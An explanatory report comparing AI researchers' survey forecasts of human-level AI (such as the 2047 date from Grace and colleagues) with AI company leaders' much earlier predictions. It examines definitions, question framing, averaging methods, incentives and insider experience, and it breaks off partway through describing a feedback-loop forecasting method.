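# Why academic surveys and AI company leaders disagree on when human-level AI will arrive

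## What researchers and company leaders have predicted

Human-level AI means AI that can do the full range of human work about as well as people do. There is no agreed test for it, and it goes by several names. Company leaders mostly speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive work, though each leader defines it a little differently. Survey researchers tend to prefer the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define more strictly. Since at least 2009, AI researchers have answered polls about when human-level AI will arrive.

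Surveys of people who publish AI research have mostly put human-level AI around the middle of the century. But the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have all suggested it is a few years away at most. Altman expects OpenAI to have AGI before the end of 2026.

### How a survey arrives at a date

Forecasters usually predict human-level AI with a 50% date, meaning the year by which they give it an even chance of having arrived. Someone whose 50% date is 2047 may also see a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within a few years. Two people can therefore share a 50% date but disagree about the probability for every other year.

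*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how the Expert Survey on Progress in AI combines thousands of people's forecasts into a single date. The survey series is run by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Each participant's forecast consists of three years, each paired with a probability. Half of the participants receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years. The other half receive the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities.

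The team then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises smoothly towards 100%, often with a long tail, so it can represent the view that human-level AI may come soon but could also take a century. The probability density is proportional to *t*^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where *t* is the number of years since the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it in time. Because the distribution has only two parameters, the fitted curve will often miss some of the three points slightly.

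Last comes the averaging. If F_i(t) is the probability that person *i* gives to HLMI having arrived within *t* years, the group's curve is

F(t) = (1/n) · [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

and the group's 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. Suppose three people give human-level AI chances of 80%, 50% and 20% of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's date, though only one of the three would have named it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging rest on judgements by the analyst.

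### The researcher surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the best-known early poll in 2012 and 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, they questioned four groups: participants at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants at two 2012 conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About 31% of the 549 people replied. Across all four groups, the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance.

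People who attend AGI conferences may be more likely to expect AGI soon, and 65% of those surveyed replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association's members. The AGI attendees supplied roughly 72 of about 170 answers. Their large share probably did not distort the result much, since the most cited authors also gave 2040, but only 29 of those authors took part. The Greek members gave 2050 and the philosophy conference attendees gave 2048.

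Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A system could meet that definition and still fail at a fair number of jobs, and it would not have to be cheap. Grace's surveys use a stricter definition, under which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". Participants must leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, judge what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without a major disruption.

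The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses the "most human professions" wording to describe the dates from Grace's surveys. This makes researchers seem more sceptical than they are, because 2047 is their date for machines that outperform people at everything.

Grace's team ran its first survey in 2016 and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The combined answers of the 352 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years after the survey. That is two decades later than the Müller and Bostrom figure from three years before. The stricter definition, the different respondents and the different method of combining answers may each account for part of the difference, but the two results are not enough to separate their effects.

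Grace and colleagues also list several smaller surveys, by Baum and colleagues in 2009, Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011, Walsh in 2017, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2018. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey of 296 researchers from two large machine-learning conferences. Its definition of human-level AI required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks. Respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

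The second survey in Grace's series ran from June to August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It received responses from 738 authors from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported the HLMI date as 2059, which Grace and colleagues later put at 2060. The expected wait was about eight years shorter than in the first survey six years before, but the date itself was only one or two years earlier.

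In October 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 people, every author it could reach from six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR). Of these, 2,778 took part, and 1,714 answered the HLMI question, since the team assigns many questions at random to only some participants to keep the survey short. Their combined 50% date was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. Other participants were asked instead about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and they gave a combined 50% date of 2116.

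The four added venues do not explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from those venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two. A statistical test on the half of participants who had supplied years also showed a shift too large to put down to chance (p = .0001). The 15% response rate leaves more room for doubt. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes several precautions. The team paid people to take part, sent reminders, and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views on AI risk would not decide who replied. When the team compared people who replied with those who did not, it found that people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as the average to reply. They also expected HLMI earlier than others, so a fully representative sample would have given a date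 somewhat before 2047, though this alone could hardly bring it near the company leaders' dates.

The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks included in both years, such as folding laundry or translating speech, the 50% date came forward by one year on average. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years off, so their dates had less room to move, but the difference is still striking.

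In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate forward without acceleration. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question. The 2047 date is therefore a little later than it would be if progress continued at the rate researchers perceived. Most (60%) also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

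Individual answers in 2023 ranged from a few years to the end of the century and beyond, so these forecasts don't represent a consensus. The combined forecast has a narrower margin of error than the one from 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, which makes the estimate of the average view more precise even though researchers disagree as widely as before.

A fourth survey followed in December 2024, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Impacts did not post the results until September 2026, in a file named "ESPAI2024". The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no HLMI date. The 2023 survey's figure of 2047 is therefore the one to compare with the company leaders' predictions, although it is now three years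 old and researchers probably expect HLMI sooner now.

### The company leaders

No one combines the company leaders' forecasts in this way. The leaders make them in interviews, essays and conference talks, they choose their own terms, and few attach a probability. The table includes the date of each statement because some are much older than others.

| Leader | Date and occasion | Term used | Forecast |
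|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026, TIME interview | AGI | A system inside OpenAI that he would call AGI by the end of 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years; previously three to five |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024, essay | Powerful AI | Could come as early as 2026, could take much longer |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, essay | Powerful AI | Could be one to two years away, could be considerably further |
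| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026, Financial Times interview | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | 12 to 18 months |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025, open letter | Superintelligence | "Now in sight"; no date |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | October 2024, Riyadh | Artificial superintelligence | 2035 |
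| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March 2024, Stanford | AGI, in the sense of passing human tests | Within five years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | October 2023, podcast | AGI | 50% chance by 2028 |

Altman gives the earliest date for AGI itself of anyone in the table. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already described an unreleased model as the automated "research intern" that the company had planned for September 2026. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, reported both statements, and its editors added that they normally avoid the subject because it is "so ill defined and unaccountable". That complaint fits Altman's forecast fairly well, because outsiders may not be able to examine the system and he would be the one calling it AGI.

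A month earlier he had made a stronger but vaguer claim. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the stage at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows. This is hard to turn into a testable forecast.

Amodei avoids the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI," meaning AI that outperforms top human experts in most relevant fields and can work on its own for long periods. This sets a higher bar for intellectual work than Müller and Bostrom's definition, but unlike HLMI, it does not require machines to do every physical job too. His forecast is also more cautious in his essays than in the short versions that circulate. He gives "as early as 2026" as the near end of a range and says in the same sentence that it could take much longer. He has sounded firmer in interviews, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete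 by AI?* (2025) lists his forecast from that year as 2026 to 2027.

Some of these predictions are hardly comparable with the rest. Zuckerberg gave no year. Son's date of 2035 was for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which would normally imply an earlier date for human-level AI. Huang sells the chips that most AI models run on and does not build a leading model. His five-year prediction was for AI that can pass any test people set for one another, which is narrower than doing people's jobs.

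### The size of the gap

Altman's date is about 21 years earlier than the researchers' date of 2047, and Hassabis's is 18 to 19 years earlier. The near end of the range in Amodei's most recent essay implies a difference of about 20 years. The usual summary that researchers and company leaders are two decades apart is correct on these figures.

However, this comparison mixes different kinds of forecast. An early date that someone calls possible is closer to a 10% date than to a 50% date, and the researchers' 10% date for HLMI in 2023 was 2027. Read strictly, Amodei's "as early as 2026" was only a year earlier than that. The disagreement is over how likely an early arrival is, and most of the leaders do not give a probability.

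Legg's forecast allows the cleanest comparison with the survey by Grace's team. In October 2023, while the team was collecting its answers, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The survey's 50% date was 2047, 19 years later. Legg's AGI concerns cognitive work, and he would presumably have given a later date under a stricter definition. But the gap does not come merely from comparing old surveys with new interviews or from mistaking a possibility for an even chance.

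Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the researchers' predicted date has moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. The company leaders' dates have moved less, and not all in the same direction. Altman's has come closer. In September 2025, he said he expected that by 2030 models would do things people cannot, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. Later, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, he set March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a fully autonomous AI researcher, and by August 2026 he was speaking of AGI within months. He was describing a different achievement each time, so the three dates do not measure how far his view has changed.

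Part of Hassabis's move from three to five years down to two to three is just the passage of time, since a window of three to five years becomes two to four after a year. He has moved his latest date earlier by perhaps a year. Amodei's earliest date has moved slightly later. It was between one and two years away in October 2024 and still one to two years away in January 2026. Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. He then moved the date a year or two later.

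Legg has predicted roughly the same date, 2028, for more than a decade. The researchers' forecast was 32 years later than his in the summer of 2022 and 19 years later in the autumn of 2023. The gap narrowed entirely because the researchers moved their forecast earlier.

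## How wording, definitions and averaging change the date

The researchers' date of 2047 is one of several that Grace's team could have drawn from its 2023 survey. The team asked about human-level AI in more than one way, and the answers depended heavily on which version people received. The company leaders also have their own definitions, so part of the two-decade gap might come from comparing answers to different questions.

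### Tasks and occupations

The HLMI question asks when machines will be able to outperform people at every task, and the FAOL question asks the same about every occupation. Both questions tell participants to judge what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The 774 people who answered about occupations gave a 50% date of 2116, 69 years later than the HLMI date. Even the 10% dates were a decade apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for occupations.

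These dates are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they should be able to do every job, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Chance is a poor explanation, because Grace and colleagues found a later date for FAOL in every survey, including gaps of 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. It is also unlikely that the more sceptical researchers happened to get the occupations question, since AI Impacts assigns the versions at random.

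*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This requirement would explain a later date only if many survey participants ignored the instruction to judge feasibility.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. If both questions describe the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the questions changed the answers. Participants may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they logically are. For example, someone might think of a task as drafting a contract and an occupation as everything a lawyer does, including the judgement needed to combine those tasks.

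The lead-up to the two questions differed too. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those answering about FAOL could allow for wars and other setbacks. They had also just forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case could easily have led them to give a later final answer. This seems a more promising explanation than the disruption clause, which would explain the gap only if respondents expected setbacks to delay automation by decades.

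People who cite the survey mostly use the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite it and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI. All seven gave the HLMI date, and only one also gave the FAOL date. The gap from Altman's forecast is about 21 years with HLMI and 90 years with FAOL, so the usual comparison already uses the question that produces the smaller gap.

### Years and probabilities

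The answers also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Participants who estimated the year for a given probability gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away. Those who estimated the probability for a given year gave it an even chance of arriving by 2057, 34 years away. The 2047 date comes from pooling the two groups.

The effect appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. According to Adamczewski's tables, participants asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. The forecasts for retail salespeople show the same effect. Participants asked about 2043 gave a median 50% chance of full automation by then, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

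Grace's team found this effect in the same direction in both 2016 and 2022, possibly because people treat the numbers in the question as hints. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that 40 years is a reasonable time for HLMI to be developed. Someone asked when HLMI becomes 90% likely may be reluctant to name a year that sounds absurdly distant.

Interviewers usually ask company leaders when AGI will arrive, and the leaders answer with a year. This is more like the survey question that asks for a year than the one that asks for a probability, so 2040 may be the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Using it would narrow the gap to about 14 years for Altman and 11 or 12 for Hassabis.

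Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, because people with a settled view should not change it so much when the wording changes. Adamczewski adds that expert opinion on the question may be unstable, in which case some of the apparent disagreement among researchers would come from which questions they were asked.

### Combining the answers

Adamczewski tested both the curve-fitting and the averaging on the 2023 data. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast, even though some of the gamma curves fit poorly. For example, one participant gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%.

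The averaging method matters more. Averaging the years that people name lets a few very late answers dominate, because there is no limit to how late a year can be. A few participants named enormous numbers, so the average wait for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because every answer must fall between 0% and 100%, but it nearly ignores how extreme a low forecast is. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with a forecast ten times lower, 0.1%, only reduces the average to 5.05%.

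An average may also match almost no one's opinion. Adamczewski found that forecasts of the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The combined date of 2116 therefore comes largely from averaging the forecasts of people who are confident that full automation will happen by about then with those of people who are confident it won't.

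Adamczewski's own version takes the median participant's probability for each year. It also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting them equally, on the grounds that both questions are about the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
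| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row is Adamczewski's recalculation, which gives a 50% date slightly earlier than the published 2116.

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the occupations answers. For each question on its own, Adamczewski's method gives nearly the same 50% date as the original method. Choosing an average or a median affects the ends of the curve more than the middle. In the early years, a minority who expect human-level AI very soon pull the average above the median, and in the later years a minority of sceptics pull it below.

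Adamczewski would rather people quote the range from 2048 to 2103 than any single year, and he does not offer 2073 as a correction. He has moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that taking the median is. Even that range leaves out a lot of the disagreement among participants. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

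None of these choices brings the researchers' date close to the leaders'. The earliest 50% date that any of the choices produces is 2040, and the others are later than 2047.

### What the leaders mean by human-level AI

The leaders' definitions are mostly easier to meet than HLMI. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a system could be useless at plumbing, surgery and childcare and still qualify if it outperformed people at enough other work.

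*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes powerful AI in much more detail. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics, and could do anything a person can do through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, though it could control robots and laboratory equipment.

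Amodei's definition does not require capable robots, whereas HLMI requires machines that can wire a house or operate on a patient more cheaply than an electrician or a surgeon can.

Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all human cognitive abilities, including scientific creativity. This requires broader abilities than OpenAI's definition, because a system that did most paid work but could not come up with an original theory would not qualify as AGI under his. His definition does not depend on physical skill or cost.

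| Term | What it must be able to do | Physical work | Must be cheaper than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Required | Yes |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Required | Yes |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Counts, but a system could qualify without much of it | No |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Outperform top experts in most relevant fields | Not required, but it can control robots | No |
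| AGI (Hassabis) | Everything the human mind can do | Not required | No |

The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. Someone who expects robotics to lag could predict AGI in 2028 and HLMI in 2040 without contradiction. The definitions are therefore a good reason to expect the leaders' dates to be earlier than the survey's, but they don't show by how much.

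### Possible dates and even chances

Amodei's "as early as 2026" is more comparable to the researchers' 10% date, 2027, than to their 50% date. But that 10% date is partly a result of averaging. Among participants who gave probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18%, but the median was 10%. The typical researcher therefore thought a very early arrival less likely than the combined curve suggests, at least when asked for probabilities.

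It is better to compare the probabilities that people give for the same year. Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The survey's curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031, so researchers probably gave HLMI a little over a 10% chance by 2028. Legg's probability was roughly four times theirs, partly because his definition was easier to meet.

Much of the apparent disagreement between researchers and Amodei's essays arises because the essays say when human-level AI could arrive, while researchers estimate when it will have an even chance of having arrived. This difference explains little of Altman's forecast, because he says he expects AGI by the end of 2026, rather than just calling it possible.

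### Asking experts about something closer to AGI

If the definition were the main cause of the gap, experts should give much earlier dates when the question leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes close to testing this. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The experts include scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

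In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Participants first gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does.

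This definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. But the dates were no earlier. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Both dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The overall probability for any year *t* up to 2100 is

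P(AGI by *t*) = 0.80 × P(AGI by *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

The experts gave the condition an 80% chance of being met. If it is met, they forecast a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80), halfway between the two forecasts. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, that happens in roughly 2057. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, so their overall chance is only 40% by 2047 and reaches 50% later.

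The 2057 figure is approximate because it combines the median probability with the median year, which may have come from different people. The median of people's overall forecasts could be somewhat different.

The question is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. An earlier wave included a similarly worded question, about what share of panelists would say that AI had followed a particular scenario, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the report after a reader objected in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If panelists are slow to agree that AGI exists, the survey's dates will be too late, but the panel would have to lag by about two decades to bring 2050 near the leaders' forecasts.

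LEAP's definition still differs from the leaders' definitions. LEAP counts only systems that are on sale, while Altman was talking about one inside OpenAI. LEAP also requires success in every non-physical occupation, which is much stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's charter. A panel asked about OpenAI's definition would probably give an earlier date than 2050. But the experts' dates were still far from the leaders' even with physical work left out, and physical work is the most obvious difference between HLMI and what the leaders describe.

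Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on another survey that used the HLMI wording, with 421 forecasters whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. These forecasters had chosen to follow news about AI progress, so they are not a representative sample of any particular group, and they answered about a year later than the researchers in Grace's survey. Still, the question covered machines that do every task, including physical work, and the forecasters' 50% date was 17 years earlier than the researchers'.

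## Incentives, inside knowledge and beliefs about progress

Forecasters who answered the same HLMI question gave dates as far apart as 2030 and 2047, so much of the disagreement must come from differences among the forecasters. Company leaders profit from AI, entered the field with high expectations of it, and see new models before the public does. They may also have different views about what drives progress.

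### What companies gain from short dates

AI companies spend heavily on computing power years before they can hope to earn the money back. Investors are more likely to cover those costs, and engineers to join, if they think human-level AI is close. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the industry's best-known critics, has often accused company leaders of exaggerating how near AGI is in order to raise money.

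John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) calls it a marketing term that McCarthy and his colleagues chose partly to appeal to their funder. She is discussing the name, not forecasts, but her argument suggests that academics, who compete for grants, could also gain from predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon.

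On 10 November 2026, Anthropic launched the roadshow for its stock market listing, in which executives pitch the shares to investors (Anthropic, *Announcements*). Later that month, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described it as a public company worth $1 trillion. People who buy at that price are betting on much higher earnings, and the bet looks better if they believe powerful AI is a year or two away. But investors can sue over misleading claims, which gives executives a reason to be careful.

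The people with the most money to gain don't give the earliest dates, which suggests that money isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Huang, Son and Zuckerberg all have enormous sums at stake, but Huang and Son gave later dates than Altman, and Zuckerberg gave none.

Legg is the clearest example of someone who predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon before he had a commercial stake in it. He has said that he formed his view around 2001, and by 2009 he was predicting on his personal blog that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. His forecast has hardly changed since, although his financial stake in AI has grown a great deal.

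Some people with no AI product to sell also expect AGI fairly soon. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build a public record of accuracy. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by January 2025. The median moved somewhat later during 2025. The system in the Metaculus question has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things, which is much less demanding than outperforming people at every task. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a date of 2043 in 2023.

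Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, are closer to those of the company leaders. During 2025, two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo is independent of the companies, but he is not a complete outsider because he used to work at OpenAI.

Independent forecasters don't always give early dates either, since the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave 2047. Incentives therefore seem a poor explanation for why anyone believes in early dates. They may better explain how leaders talk about those dates, for example why a leader would mention only the earliest year in their range in an interview.

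Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey of researchers. Both support work on the risks of advanced AI, so any pressure from them would probably favour earlier dates. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it spent much of what it raised on paying participants.

### Who runs AI companies and who answers surveys

People who expect AGI within ten years are more likely to start a company to build it than people who think it is 50 years away. Some researchers in the 2023 survey expected HLMI within a few years. If such people are the ones who go on to run AI companies, company leaders will expect HLMI sooner than researchers overall, even if no one has changed their mind or misled investors.

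Legg's career and Anthropic's history both fit this explanation. Nolan writes that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, which would be an odd choice for founders who thought powerful AI was generations away. Its staff now includes both "true believers" and "IPO hopefuls", so beliefs and financial motives are hard to separate even within one company.

Selection explains why company leaders as a group expect human-level AI early, but we can't infer from it whether they are wrong, because people who correctly foresaw rapid progress would have gone to the same companies.

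Most of the researchers who answered the survey had given the subject much less attention. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It also means most of the answers behind the 2047 date came from experts in AI who are not experts in forecasting it.

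The team asked 671 participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Since the forecasts varied so widely, many participants must have misjudged what their colleagues think.

To check whether respondents were unusual, the team looked up public information on 369 of them and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in where they worked. People from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author.

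If industry researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, surveying too few of them could make the survey's date too late. The published comparison of the two groups covers the effects they expect from HLMI but not when they expect it to arrive. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome compared with 10% among academics, and both groups gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Grace and colleagues also tested whether the predicted dates varied with respondents' characteristics and found that most factors, including citations and time in the field, made no significant difference. The subgroups they tested were small, with around 50 people in each.

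Even a real difference would have little effect on the average. If a fifth of respondents worked in industry, the share among all the authors would be about 31%. If industry researchers also expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, correcting for their underrepresentation would bring the average forward by about one year.

Where researchers studied made a larger difference. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in all three published surveys they gave significantly earlier dates than those who studied in North America. In 2016 the two groups' dates were 44 years apart. Adjusting for the lower response rate among researchers from Asia would move the survey's date by less than a year, because they already made up 39% of the HLMI sample.

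No one has explained the regional difference. The researchers have similar jobs and publish at the same conferences, yet their dates differ by a decade or more, so something other than technical knowledge must affect their answers. But region does not explain the leaders' views, because Altman and Amodei studied in the United States, where researchers tend to give later dates.

### What insiders can see

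Company leaders can try out models months before the public can. That lead justifies a two-decade difference in forecasts only if seeing the next model changes a person's expectations for all later progress. The researchers' HLMI date shifted by 13 years after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that a new model can have this effect.

A survey of Anthropic staff provides rare evidence of what insiders below the top level think. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked employees and US adults mostly the same questions. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of these staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

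*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that the 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults sampled in August 2026 had similar views of what AI could already do. This counts against the idea that insiders expect more because they know of abilities hidden from everyone else. Insiders with such knowledge should have rated today's AI more highly, unless they left unreleased models out of their answers.

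Anthropic's staff and US adults differed more in how much time they said AI saved them. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of US adults. Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains the disagreement better than different theories about the economy, since people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. When the team put the answers into an economic model, the median employee's beliefs implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Beliefs about time saved contributed the most to that gap.

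The survey can't separate the effect of experience from the other explanations. Anthropic's employees chose to work there, many stood to gain from the listing about three months later, and much of their work is programming, which is unusually well suited to AI. The comparison group is also the general public, who know less about AI than the researchers in Grace's surveys.

There is better evidence that the experience itself is real. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, AI agents were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. But people had become the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would have needed half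 their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

People may still overestimate how much they gain from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, respondents said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier research, which found that people can greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Working closely with AI every day could therefore make insiders both better informed and too optimistic.

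Yann LeCun had inside access but has long argued that the language models behind the current boom will not reach human level. He founded Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013 and stayed with the company, now Meta, until late 2025. Meta's models trailed the best ones by the time he left, so he did not have quite the same inside knowledge as Altman or Amodei. He now runs a start-up developing a rival approach, which gives him a commercial interest in language models falling short. Although he is the industry's best-known sceptic, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least several years and perhaps a decade, which is closer to the company leaders' forecasts than to the researchers' 2047.

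### Whether AI will speed up its own development

The argument for early dates starts with scaling, the finding that models improve fairly predictably when companies train them with more computing power and data. The second step is the expectation that AI will do a growing share of AI research. Better models would then help build better models, and progress would accelerate.

The median participant in the 2023 survey thought there was about an even chance that the argument for this feedback loop was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. But the question assumed that HLMI already existed, while company leaders expect the loop to begin earlier and to help bring about human-level AI.

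The order in which researchers expected jobs to be automated shows the same difference. They expected AI researchers to be automated later than truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, and later than the arrival of HLMI. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often gave one in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Someone who thinks AI research will be one of the last jobs AI can do has little reason to expect that automating it will speed up the automation of other jobs.

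The AI Futures Project has tried to turn the feedback loop into a date. Its forecast is for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a step towards AGI and not AGI itself. A simple version of the method needs three numbers:

- *u*, how many times faster AI makes programmers today
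- *U*, how many times faster they would be once the automated coder exists
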